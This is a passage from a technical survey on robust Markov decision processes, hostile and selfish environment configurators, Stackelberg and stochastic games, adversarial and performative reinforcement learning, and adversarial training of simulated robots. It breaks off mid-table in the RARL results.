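The fork is s-rectangular because only one state has uncertain transitions. It is not sa-rectangular, because a success chance of 0.3 on the left always comes with 0.8 on the right. An adversary that could choose separately for each action would combine 0.3 on the left with 0.2 on the right.

Grand-Clément dates the first paper on robust MDPs to 1973 and traces the modern sa-rectangular model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The term "s-rectangular" comes from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

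For a compact, convex and s-rectangular set, the agent can find a robust policy by solving the robust Bellman equation. A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own boundary, which ensures that a worst case exists. Every finite set is compact. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Let v(s) be the best return that the agent can guarantee from state s onwards. Then

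v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P(s) in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Here π(s) is the agent's probability distribution over actions in state s, and 𝒫ₛ is the set of transition probabilities the adversary can choose from in that state. The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation breaks one long game into a small game for each state.

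Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess at v, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, for example, 44 rounds bring the largest error below 1% of its original size.

If the set is sa-rectangular, each round is easier still. The adversary's worst choice for one action no longer affects the others, so the equation becomes

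v(s) = max over a of min over P(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The agent works out the worst case for each action and takes the action whose worst case is best. Randomising doesn't help, so a deterministic policy is enough. At the fork, the worst cases would be 0.3 for left and 0.2 for right, so the robot would always go left.

In the s-rectangular case the agent may have to randomise, sometimes with irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a discount factor of ½ in which the best policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A computer can only approximate such a policy, though it can do so to any desired accuracy.

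### What goes wrong without rectangularity

In practice, uncertainty about one state is often linked to uncertainty about another. Suppose a customer knows that the milk is on shelf A or shelf B, but not which. Checking both shelves is sure to find it. A rectangular set would let the adversary choose separately at each shelf, so it would also include a shop with no milk on either. A customer who planned for that shop would see no reason to go.

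Grand-Clément uses a small example to show how such links complicate the choice of policy. One unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects two states, and only the agent's first action counts. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, while the other action always gives −1. In state B, one action always gives 0, and the other gives 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

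An agent that is certain to start in B should sit out, because the bet always loses if p is 0. If the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, a p of 1 hurts it in A but makes the bet in B always win. It can then guarantee an expected return of ¼ by taking the bet half the time, but only 0 by always sitting out. The right choice in B therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in A, even though it will never visit A. No policy here is best for every distribution of starting states, although such a policy always exists in ordinary MDPs and in robust ones with a compact, convex and s-rectangular set.

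Without rectangularity, the calculations also become much harder, and even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Goh and coauthors turns this into a problem about routes. A traveller moves between towns on one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home town. The traveller has no decisions to make. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and wants to keep the traveller away from home. As an extra rule, the probabilities on the roads leading into each town must add up to 1, just like those on the roads leading out.

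Under this rule, the average time between visits home cannot exceed the number of towns. The adversary can reduce the traveller's discounted return to the theoretical minimum only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The extra rule causes this difficulty because it makes the roads out of each town depend on the roads out of all the others.

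According to Grand-Clément, finding the policy with the best worst-case return remains NP-hard even when there are just two possible environments, each with an arbitrary transition model.

No weaker condition is enough in general. Grand-Clément shows that, for a compact convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. Some non-rectangular sets remain tractable when these choices are restricted, for example when the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state.

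Uncertainty about rewards is easier to handle. The customer's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the customer collects it. For a given policy, the shop owner changes these weights if she moves the shelves, but not if she changes only the prices. So when only the rewards are uncertain, the agent can find a robust policy without any rectangularity assumption. If there is a finite list of possible reward functions, the task is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

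### When the order of moves matters

In a robust MDP the agent commits first and the adversary responds. With a configurator the order is reversed, so a hostile one solves a different problem,

min over P in 𝒫 of [ max over π of R(π, P) ].

The agent's return in this version is never lower than in the robust one, because here the agent moves second and knows what the environment has chosen. Strong duality holds when the two returns are equal, meaning that the order of moves makes no difference.

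At the fork, the answer depends on what the hostile configurator is able to choose.

| What the configurator can choose | Configurator first, and the agent sees the choice | Agent first, with a fixed action | Agent first, free to randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the two configurations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Any mixture of the two | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The worst case for each action separately | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

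In the top row, a configurator who moves first can limit the agent to 0.9 with configuration 1 or 0.8 with configuration 2. She picks configuration 2, and the agent goes right. If the agent had to commit first, it could guarantee itself at most 0.55, so it gains 0.25 from seeing the configuration before committing.

In the middle row, the configurator can set up an environment that is 5/12 configuration 1 and 7/12 configuration 2. Left then succeeds with probability 5/12 × 0.9 + 7/12 × 0.3 = 0.55, and so does right. Seeing this environment doesn't help the agent, because neither direction is better. The agent can also still guarantee 0.55 when it moves first, because its return in a mixture is a weighted average of its returns in the two configurations, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

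The configurator could produce the same effect by picking one of the two configurations at random, but only if she hid the result. If the agent saw which configuration she had picked, it would get 0.9 or 0.8, about 0.84 on average, and she would do better to choose configuration 2 openly.

In the bottom row, the configurator sets left to 0.3 and right to 0.2, whatever she expects the agent to do. She loses nothing by going first because she does not need to adapt.

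Grand-Clément proves that both patterns hold in general. Strong duality holds for every compact sa-rectangular set, convex or not, and for every compact convex s-rectangular set. For sa-rectangular sets, the argument is the same as in the bottom row. The adversary picks the worst probabilities for each action, given the values of the next states, and this choice does not depend on which action the agent takes.

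The convex s-rectangular case needs more work. By a classical minimax theorem, the order of moves does not matter when the payoff is linear in each side's choice and both sides can mix their options. The return of a whole episode is not linear in this way, because each transition probability can affect the agent many times. But the expression inside the robust Bellman equation covers a single step and is linear in each choice. The theorem therefore applies in each state separately, and rectangularity makes it possible to combine the results.

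Suppose an s-rectangular set is not convex, like the set of two configurations at the fork. Then strong duality among policies that depend only on the current state holds if and only if a configurator who moves first would gain nothing from mixing configurations. At the fork she would gain 0.25 from mixing, so strong duality fails.

When the configurator shares the agent's reward, as in the cooperative model of Metelli and colleagues, the order of optimisation never matters. Both parties maximise the same return, and two maximisations can be done in either order whatever the shape of the set. The conditions on the set are needed only because one party maximises while the other minimises.

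### An environment that changes during play

So far the adversary has chosen one transition model and kept to it. If the agent faces the same decision many times, it may be able to learn which model that is. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent returns to a fork every second step. One direction leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0. The adversary decides in advance which direction leads where.

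A stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, can do no better than toss a coin every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 2.37. An agent with a memory needs to toss the coin only once. If it reaches the good state, it repeats the action it chose for ever, and if it reaches the bad state, it switches to the other one. Its return is 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. The uncertainty set in this example has only two members, so it isn't convex, and an agent that used the robust Bellman equation would miss the better policy.

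This advantage disappears if the adversary can keep the agent from learning. The adversary could choose an even mixture, in which each direction leads to the good state half the time, or choose again at every visit, favouring the direction the agent is less likely to take. Either way, the best return the agent can guarantee falls back to 2.37.

Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries that may choose a new transition model at each step, according to what they know when they choose.

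1. One has seen the agent's current state and its action. Only the permitted probabilities for each separate action now matter, so any links between actions or states lose their force. In the example, this adversary can send the agent to the bad state every time, for a return of 0. At the single fork, it holds the agent to 0.3.
2. Another has seen the state but not the action. Links between the actions within a state still restrain it, but links between states do not.
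3. The last has to choose before it sees the state, so every link in the original set still applies to its choice at each step.

The shape of the uncertainty set can therefore represent an assumption about timing. Grand-Clément proves that, against the adversary that sees actions, it is optimal for the agent to plan as if it faced a fixed model from the smallest sa-rectangular set containing 𝒫. The agent also needs no memory, since some stationary policy is optimal.

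This gives a practical reason to use an sa-rectangular set even when the real environment has links that the set leaves out. If someone could alter the environment after seeing what the agent does, those links would not protect the agent. If the environment stays fixed for the whole episode, the same set makes the agent too cautious. At the fork, an agent that planned for the worst case of each action would always go left and guarantee 0.3, although it could guarantee 0.55 by tossing a coin to choose.

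### Does a hostile configurator produce a robust policy?

Ramponi and colleagues relate their model to robust MDPs in a single remark. When the configurator's reward is the opposite of the agent's, they write, "the resulting equilibrium corresponds to a robust policy". They explain that the configurator then places the agent in the worst possible environment while the agent maximises its return.

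The fork is a counterexample. In their model, the configurator commits first and chooses from a finite list. A hostile configurator picks configuration 2, and the agent responds by going right and gets 0.8. Going right guarantees only 0.2, the lowest guarantee of any policy at the fork, so it is not a robust policy. The robust return is 0.55, not 0.8. The two models define the worst possible environment differently. For the configurator, it is the environment in which the agent's best policy does worst, while in a robust MDP it is the one in which the policy already chosen does worst.

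Garrido-Merchán calls one model an exact reduction of another if a theorem gives a translation between them that preserves both the values and the solutions. The correspondence is a structural analogy if the two models share a form but the translation fails or needs assumptions that do not hold in general. By this standard, the link between hostile configuration and robustness is a structural analogy that becomes exact under certain conditions.

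The returns match when strong duality holds. A finite list of two or more different transition models is never convex, so the theorem for convex sets doesn't cover the model of Ramponi and colleagues. The theorem for sa-rectangular sets could apply, but only if the list contained every combination of the options for each state and action, which a list of complete shop layouts rarely would.

Grand-Clément's theorems are about tasks without a fixed end, but they extend to episodes of H steps if we treat the same state at two steps as two different states. For the set to be rectangular, the adversary must then be free to choose new transition probabilities at each step, whereas the configurator of Ramponi and colleagues fixes one transition model for the whole episode.

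In some problems the returns match for a simpler reason. In the gridworld of Ramponi and colleagues, a stronger obstacle never helps the agent, whatever its policy, so a hostile configurator would choose the strongest one whether she moved first or second. This reasoning does not apply to their simulated market, where a random layout that is bad for one route may well be good for another.

The policies can differ even when the returns match. Suppose the configurator at the fork can use mixtures and sets both directions to 0.55. The even coin toss is a best response to this environment, but so is "always left", which guarantees only 0.3. Grand-Clément shows that, for compact convex s-rectangular sets, the agent's robust policy is always among its best responses to the adversary's worst-case model. However, a best response to that model may not be robust. The strong tie-breaking rule does not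 help, because the configurator does equally well from all the agent's best responses when the rewards are opposed.

The equilibrium therefore gives a robust policy only if the rewards are exactly opposed, the order of moves does not affect the return, and the agent chooses a robust policy from among its best responses. An agent that can see the configuration before it acts, and knows that it will not change, does not need a robust policy because it can respond to the configuration it sees.

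### A configurator who is selfish but not hostile

Most of the configurators in the previous section were not trying to hurt anyone. Suppose the configurator at the fork earns 1 whenever the robot goes left, perhaps because she owns a business on that road, and does not care whether the robot succeeds. She expects the robot to observe the configuration and respond to it. In configuration 2 it would go right and she would earn nothing, so she chooses configuration 1. The robot goes left and succeeds with probability 0.9.

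A robot that stuck to the robust policy would toss its coin and succeed with probability 0.55. Its chance of success would be 0.35 lower than it could be, because it would be guarding against someone who, for her own reasons, had given it the best environment available. The coin toss would also remove her reason for choosing that environment, since she earns ½ on average from a robot that tosses a coin, whichever configuration she picks. She could then pick configuration 2 without earning any less.

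The robust policy has the advantage of requiring no theory of the configurator's motives. The even coin toss yields 0.55 against a friend, an enemy, a shopkeeper or the weather. However, the policy does require a correct account of what the configurator can do. If she had a third configuration in which both directions always failed, and the robot's designer had left it out of the uncertainty set, the guarantee of 0.55 would not hold.

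An agent that relies on a theory of the configurator's motives runs the opposite risk. Suppose the robot cannot see the configuration but believes that the configurator wants it to go left and has chosen configuration 1 to attract it. If the robot goes left and the belief is right, it gets 0.9. If the configurator is hostile and has foreseen the robot's choice, it gets 0.3. Let q be the probability that the belief is right. Going left is then better on average than tossing the coin if 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.55, that is, if q exceeds 5/12, or about 42%.

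The belief must also stay true when the agent acts on it. A configurator who wants the robot to go left has a reason to choose configuration 1 only while she thinks the robot's decision depends on it. If she learns that the robot goes left without checking the configuration, she no longer needs to make the left road good. The agent therefore has the best grounds for trust when it can check the configuration, or at least when the configurator thinks it can.

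In some problems, a policy can be cautious without giving up as much return, because several policies can share the best worst-case return but differ in how well they do elsewhere. Grand-Clément describes a case with two possible environments in which the best guarantee is 1. One robust policy earns 1 in both environments, while another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. An algorithm that looks only at the worst case ranks the two policies equally. A designer can break the tie by first finding all the policies with the best guarantee and then choosing the one with the highest total return across the environments. This doesn't help at the fork, because the even coin toss is the only policy that guarantees 0.55.

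## An opponent that acts during play

The configurators discussed so far made one choice and then left the environment alone. An opponent in a board game responds to every move, and a coastguard decides at every stop where to send its boat next. When both parties keep acting, each has to account for the other's future choices as well as the current state.

### Stochastic games

A stochastic game is an MDP with more than one player. In each state, every player picks an action, and the combined actions determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman later proposed it for reinforcement learning under the name "Markov game".

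Shapley studied the zero-sum case with discounting. If v(s) is what the first player can guarantee from state s, then

v(s) = max over x of min over y of Σ x(a) y(b) [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ],

where x and y are the two players' probabilities over their actions a and b. This closely resembles the robust Bellman equation, and Grand-Clément links rectangular robust MDPs to zero-sum stochastic games. Each player has an optimal stationary policy, and it makes no difference who announces a policy first.

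In a general-sum game, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Vorobeychik and Singh note in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* that a stationary Nash equilibrium always exists.

A game can be general-sum even if every payment is a pure transfer, because the players may discount the future differently. In an example from *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), Max has a discount factor of 0.9 and Min has one of 0.1. Min can stay where she is, for 0, or move to a state that Max controls. There Max can either collect 1 from her at every step forever, or pay her 1 and send her back. If Min expects Max to collect, she stays put and both get 0. If Max commits to paying her with probability 10/19, her expected discounted loss from moving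 is zero, because she gives so little weight to later losses. His expected return is then about 6.6 if she moves.

If Max can also offer a side payment, he can do better. The impatient Min values the loss from moving and then paying 1 per step forever at only 1/9, so he gives her 1/9 to move and keeps about 8.89. Opposed rewards therefore make the order of moves irrelevant only if the two parties also discount the future equally. A patient configurator may have good reason to treat an impatient agent well for a while, even though any reward one gains is lost by the other.

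### The shop as a stochastic game

A configuration problem with a finite list of configurations can be written as a stochastic game. The game adds a starting state in which only the configurator acts, by choosing a configuration, and the agent makes every choice after that. Each later state combines the agent's state in the environment with the chosen configuration, so M configurations of an environment with S states give a game with M × S + 1 states. The shop, with three layouts and five states, becomes a game with 16 states.

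Solving this game backwards gives the same Stackelberg outcome as before, in which the milk is behind the snacks, the owner gets 3 and the customer gets 6.

A Nash equilibrium need not give the same answer. Suppose the customer's policy is to take the main aisle only if the milk is by the door. All three layouts then earn the owner 1, so she loses nothing by putting the milk by the door, and the customer gets 8. Neither can gain by deviating alone, but the equilibrium depends on an empty threat. A customer who found the milk behind the snacks would get 6 by walking past them and only 5 by joining the queue. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring each policy to be a best response in every state, including states that play never reaches. This requirement is called subgame perfection.

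The owner cannot commit at all if the two parties choose at the same time. If there is any chance that the customer takes the main aisle, the owner does best to put both the snacks and the sweets in the way. The customer expects this and joins the queue. The owner gets 1 and the customer 5, so both do worse than if the owner had fixed a layout that the customer could see. The owner would like to promise a short walk, but without commitment the customer has no reason to believe her.

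The usual stochastic game also assumes that both players know the rewards. In the model of Ramponi and colleagues, the configurator knows less and uses the AfOCL and RfOCL algorithms to learn what the agent will do. The agent may not know that anyone is configuring its environment.

An equilibrium solver also returns a policy for each player, but the owner controls only her own. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) point out in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* that if a game has several equilibria and the players follow different ones, the combination may not be an equilibrium. A leader who commits avoids this problem because the follower only has to respond to what she has announced.

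### Committing to a whole policy

A leader who acts throughout the game can commit to a policy instead of a single configuration. Vorobeychik and Singh use the example of a boat that guards five targets around New York Harbor. The attacker sees where the boat is and knows the probabilities of its next moves. At each step he can attack one of the targets or wait. The two most valuable targets are too far apart for the boat to go directly from one to the other, so the defender needs a randomized patrol that leaves neither exposed for too long.

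A stationary policy is sufficient in an ordinary MDP and in Shapley's zero-sum games, but not always for a leader in a general-sum game. Vorobeychik and Singh originally published a purported proof that it was sufficient for the leader too. Their corrected version includes a counterexample suggested by Vincent Conitzer.

The counterexample can be illustrated with a visit to a park. A visitor first decides whether to drop litter, which raises his payoff slightly and lowers the park keeper's by a large amount M. At the exit, the keeper decides whether to fine him, which doesn't affect her own payoff. The state at the exit does not record whether he littered, so a keeper with a stationary policy must treat all visitors alike. Whether she fines everyone or no one, the visitor does better by littering. A keeper who remembers what he did can fine only those who litter, and then nobody does. Since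 M can be arbitrarily large, so can the gap between the best stationary policy and the best policy with memory.

Adding the litter to the state would solve the problem in the park. In general, though, the leader may need to react to anything in the history, and a state that records all of it grows with every step.

Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, asked what happens if the leader has to use a stationary policy anyway. They require her policy to be the best one from every starting state, and they give a game in which no policy meets this condition. In another game, the step-by-step equations have a solution, but value iteration may not find it. Neither problem arises when the follower's best response in each state doesn't depend on what comes later, for example when the leader alone controls the transitions.

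### Computing the best commitment

Working backwards can leave the leader worse off because her later actions influence the follower's earlier ones. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or to take the larger share and end the game. A leader who works backwards plans to take the larger share on her last turn. The follower would therefore take it on the turn before, so she takes it at once, and she gets 1 and he gets 0. If she could commit to letting the pot grow, he would have a reason to let it grow too, and they could end up with 2 for her and 4 for him.

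A computer can efficiently find the best commitment in a one-shot game. Letchford and colleagues proved that this is not true in most stochastic games. The result depends on how much the leader can remember and whether she can send signals to the follower.

| What the leader remembers | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current state | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A fixed number of past steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
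| The whole history | NP-hard | Efficient approximation |

The hardness proof for a leader who remembers everything but can't send signals uses the knapsack problem, which is also used to show that choosing the best bonus rewards is hard. The follower first decides whether to enter or to leave and lose W. If he enters, he is assigned one of N items at random. He can hand over the item, in which case the leader gains N times its value and he loses N times its weight, or he can refuse. If he refuses, the leader can either impose the same loss on him or let him go.

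The follower hands over an item only if she has committed to punishing him for refusing. She would like to threaten him over every item, but each threat makes entering less attractive to him. His expected loss from entering is the total weight of the items covered by threats, so he enters only if that total is at most W. Choosing the most valuable threats within this limit is the knapsack problem.

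Signals help because they let the leader share the result of a coin toss with the follower. In one game from Letchford and colleagues, the follower can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue to a second stage. If he continues, the players can coordinate on the leader's favourite outcome, worth 2 to her and a tiny amount to him, or on his favourite, worth 0 to her and 2 to him. If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing.

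Without signals, the leader gets 0. The follower chooses her favourite outcome only if she aims for it almost every time, but then he would rather take the payoff of 1 at the start. With signals, she can toss a coin that slightly favours him and tell him the result when he reaches the second stage. He expects a little more than 1, so he continues, and she expects a little less than 1.

The approximation algorithm of Letchford and colleagues keeps a set of achievable pairs of returns for each state and repeatedly removes those that would require the follower to act against his own interest. The leader can act against hers because her commitment binds her. In randomly generated games, Letchford and colleagues found that commitment mattered less as the discount factor rose. When the future counts for more, threats of later punishment can sustain an agreement without commitment. The leader still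 benefited from choosing which equilibrium the players followed, often at the follower's expense.

Dibangoye and colleagues instead turn the leader's problem into an MDP that she can solve alone. Each state is a "credible set", which contains every probability distribution over histories that the follower could have brought about, given what the leader has committed to so far. The current credible set and the leader's next decision rule determine the next credible set. She receives a reward only at the end. It is the highest return she gets from any of the distributions that are best for the follower.

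The translation preserves the leader's best return, so it is an exact reduction in Garrido-Merchán's sense. However, credible sets grow quickly, although the leader can discard any situation that is worse for both players than another with the same probabilities over current states. She also has to know the game's transition probabilities and the follower's rewards. Garrido-Merchán warns in general that a reduction that works for planning may not help an agent that still has to learn the model.

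Practical methods tend to rely on assumptions that make the problem easier. *CoNav-UAV* (2026), an application to drones flying at two altitudes, lists what existing methods require, including that the leader knows the follower's objective or can obtain the follower's best response to any policy. Neither condition holds for the drones, so *CoNav-UAV* alternates between training the leader and training the follower.

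### Learning that goes round in circles

If the players do not know the best policies, they can try to improve their estimates step by step. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* studies a simple version in which the transitions and rewards are known. Each player has a table with a Q-value for every state and pair of actions. In each round, the algorithm uses the follower's current table to find his best response to each of the leader's actions, then finds the leader's best action given those responses. It uses these choices to update both tables.

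Unlike value iteration in an ordinary MDP, these updates do not always shrink the error, because the leader's expected return jumps when the follower's answer changes. After k rounds, the proven bound on the error of the leader's table is

6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ).

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second does not. The number ε is the most that either player could lose if the other departed from the current choices. A large enough ε always exists, but the bound may then be too loose to be useful. In the only experiment, γ is 0.8 and the follower would lose 0.5 at the equilibrium if the leader switched actions. The second term is therefore at least 7.5, although no entry in the follower's equilibrium table is above 4.1. The actual errors shrank steadily towards zero, so the bound was far too loose in this case.

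According to the same analysis, the updates can also cycle forever, but it gives no conditions for when this happens. Its experiment could not have shown a cycle because the game has only one state. Every action therefore leads to the same future, and after the first update the players' choices depend only on immediate rewards.

A game with two states can produce one. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman described such games in 2005. Suppose a token is in either the leader's room or the follower's, and whoever has it decides whether to keep it or send it to the other. The discount factor is ¾, and the rewards are as follows.

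| Action | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps the token | 1 | 0 |
| Leader sends the token | 0 | 3 |
| Follower keeps the token | 3 | 1 |
| Follower sends the token | 0 | 0 |

If the follower keeps the token whenever he has it, the leader prefers to send it to him, for a return of 9 instead of 4. Once she does, he prefers to send it back so that she will send it again, which is worth about 5.1 to him instead of 4. But if he sends it back, she gets nothing from sending it and prefers to keep it. He then has no reason to send it back, so he keeps it, and the cycle starts again. If both tables start at zero, the choices soon repeat every five rounds. The theorem doesn't apply to this game because it is about the distance to an equilibrium of deterministic choices, and this game has no such equilibrium.

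The leader would escape the cycle if she could commit to a whole policy. If she committed to keeping the token, the follower would keep it too, and she would get 4 when starting with it. She could do better by committing to send it with probability ⅔ each time. The follower would then be indifferent between keeping the token and returning it, and if he broke the tie in her favour, she would get about 8.4. The algorithm cannot find this solution because it lets her commit only to her action in the current state. It recomputes that action in every round, taking the follower's behaviour in the other room as given.

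### Hostile rewards and hostile transitions

The opponents above all have fixed rewards of their own. In an adversarial MDP, the environment may change in any way from round to round. The agent tries to keep its learning regret low compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. How well it can do this depends mainly on whether the changes affect the rewards or the transitions.

Suppose the owner changes the prices every week but never moves the shelves. As in a robust MDP with uncertain rewards, she then cannot change how often each policy collects each reward, so the best policy in hindsight is the best policy for the average prices.

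Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) used this kind of structure in *Online Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm is the MDP-Expert method that Dinh and colleagues later applied to strategic adversaries. It places a separate learner in every state, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with good long-run values. After T steps its regret is at most of the order of

τ² √(T log A),

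where A is the number of actions and τ measures how long the process takes to forget where it started. The average regret per step therefore approaches zero. The result assumes that the agent knows the transition model and sees the whole reward function after each step.

Average transition probabilities no longer help a customer plan a route if the shop's owner moves the shelves. For example, the milk might be two left turns away in odd weeks and two right turns away in even weeks. A customer who always goes left twice finds it half the time, and one who goes left and then right never does. But a model that uses the average probabilities treats the two turns as independent, each with a one-half chance of keeping the customer on course, so it predicts that every route succeeds a quarter of the time.

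An adversary who controls the transitions can also make the agent's observations useless. For example, if a lock has a code of 20 binary digits and clicks after each correct digit, the agent can find the code one digit at a time. An MDP can represent this feedback with two states, "correct so far" and "already wrong". The adversary can swap the meaning of these states at random before each attempt. The agent then learns nothing until the end, when the lock opens or stays shut, and it may have to try all 2²⁰ codes (more than a million), while the best fixed policy enters the right code every time.

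Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, for an agent that cannot see its opponent's actions. Over K episodes of H steps, the opponent can force any learner into regret of order min{√(2ᴴK), K}. The agent may therefore learn almost nothing useful unless the number of episodes is exponential in their length. If it aims only for its security level, the value it can guarantee against any opponent, it can keep its regret to roughly K^(2/3).

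With more information, the agent can achieve low regret, but the computation can still be infeasible. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm for an agent that sees the transitions and losses after each round. If the influence of past states fades quickly enough, its regret against N policies over T rounds is of the order of √(T log N) + log N. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but log N is only about 69. However, the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy, which is impossible with 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

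With fixed transitions, a separate learner in each state can replace all those weights. When an opponent chooses both the losses and the transitions, an efficient general method would also efficiently solve the problem of learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner must find a secret set of positions in strings of bits. Each string is labelled by whether the bits in those positions have an even or odd sum, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers rely on this problem being difficult.

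These results allow the adversary to change the transitions completely in every round. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered milder interference in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*. They add up how far the transition model in each round departs from a fixed one and call the total C. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and treating the size of the MDP as fixed, their algorithm's regret over T rounds is of the order of

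√T + C.

With C = 0, this is the usual rate for hostile losses. If C grows more slowly than T, the average regret still approaches zero, but if the adversary interferes substantially in every round, the guarantee is no longer useful. A second version of the algorithm does not need to know C in advance. If a shop owner occasionally rearranges the shop, the customer's extra loss is therefore proportional to the amount of rearranging, even if the owner chooses the worst moments.

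### An environment that reacts to the agent's policy

The agent can also move first. A navigation service that sends many drivers over a bridge changes the traffic on it, and a spam filter changes what spammers write. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models this by letting the rewards and the transition model depend on the agent's deployed policy.

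An agent can then look for two kinds of policy. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return once the environment has reacted to it. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it produces, so retraining would not change it.

An invented example with a single decision shows the difference. A delivery company sends a share x of its vans over a bridge and the rest by a side road. Each trip by the side road is worth 0.4, and each trip over the bridge is worth 1 − x once other drivers have adjusted to the company's choice. The stable share is 0.6, because both routes are then worth 0.4. But the average trip is worth most, 0.49, at a share of 0.3. Retraining on current traffic data does not lead the company to that share, because at 0.3 the bridge looks better than the side road.

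Simple retraining might not reach the stable share. If no vans use the bridge, it looks ideal, so the company sends every van over it. The bridge then becomes worthless, and the company sends none. Mandal and colleagues prevent such swings with regularisation, a penalty that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the environment reacts.

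For the delivery company, subtracting half the sum of the squared shares, ½(x² + (1 − x)²), is enough to make the shares settle. If no vans use the bridge at first, the share that does goes to 0.8, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and settles at about 0.53. The average trip is then worth about 0.44, more than at the original stable point but less than the best possible value.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies environments that take time to react, so current conditions also depend on earlier ones. An agent that retrains too early would respond to an environment that is still changing. The paper's method waits several rounds between updates and combines the data from all of them.

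None of this requires the environment to have aims. The drivers on the bridge may have no interest in the delivery company. If the bridge's owner sets tolls to maximise revenue, the company is a Stackelberg leader and the owner is its follower. If the owner wants only to harm the company, the company's best policy is a robust one. The company may be unable to distinguish these cases using data from a single deployment, and what it should do next depends on how conditions on the bridge would change under a policy it has not yet tried.

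## Adversaries built into training

The delivery company had to send vans over the bridge to learn how traffic there responded. A designer with a simulator can create a hostile environment before deployment by training a second learner to make the agent's task harder. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), from 2017, and PAIRED, from 2020, established this approach. The second learner pushes a simulated robot in RARL and builds mazes in PAIRED. The two systems differ most in the reward the designer gives this adversary.

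### Pushing a simulated robot

Engineers often train robots in simulation because practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The simulator never matches reality exactly, so a policy that relies on the simulated friction may fail on a real floor. The designer could build an uncertainty set from everything that might differ, but listing all the differences is hard. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed that modelling errors act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact opposing the motion. They reasoned that a policy able to withstand such forces should also cope with changes in friction and mass.

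"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trains a protagonist, the learner that controls the robot, against an adversary. At every time step, both observe the state and choose an action. The protagonist moves the joints, and the adversary applies forces at points the designer has selected. These forces act on the foot of a one-legged hopping robot, or on the centre of the pole in an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, so the two play a zero-sum stochastic game.

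Both policies are neural networks that start with random parameters. Training then alternates between two phases.

1. The adversary's policy stays fixed. The protagonist practises against it for a set number of rounds, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts the protagonist's parameters to raise its return.
2. The protagonist's policy stays fixed. The adversary practises in the same way, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to lower the protagonist's return.

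The opponent is frozen during each phase, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP, but the full sequence of phases is not guaranteed to produce a useful policy.

The designer also sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. If it is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is too high, the adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task. Between these extremes, a stronger adversary makes the protagonist practise on worse episodes.

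The adversary learned forces that were easy to interpret. When the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up and risked running out of track. A push against the motion would have been less effective, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

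### Tests under changed mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, with and without an adversary. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each method, plus or minus one standard deviation, in tests without disturbance.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
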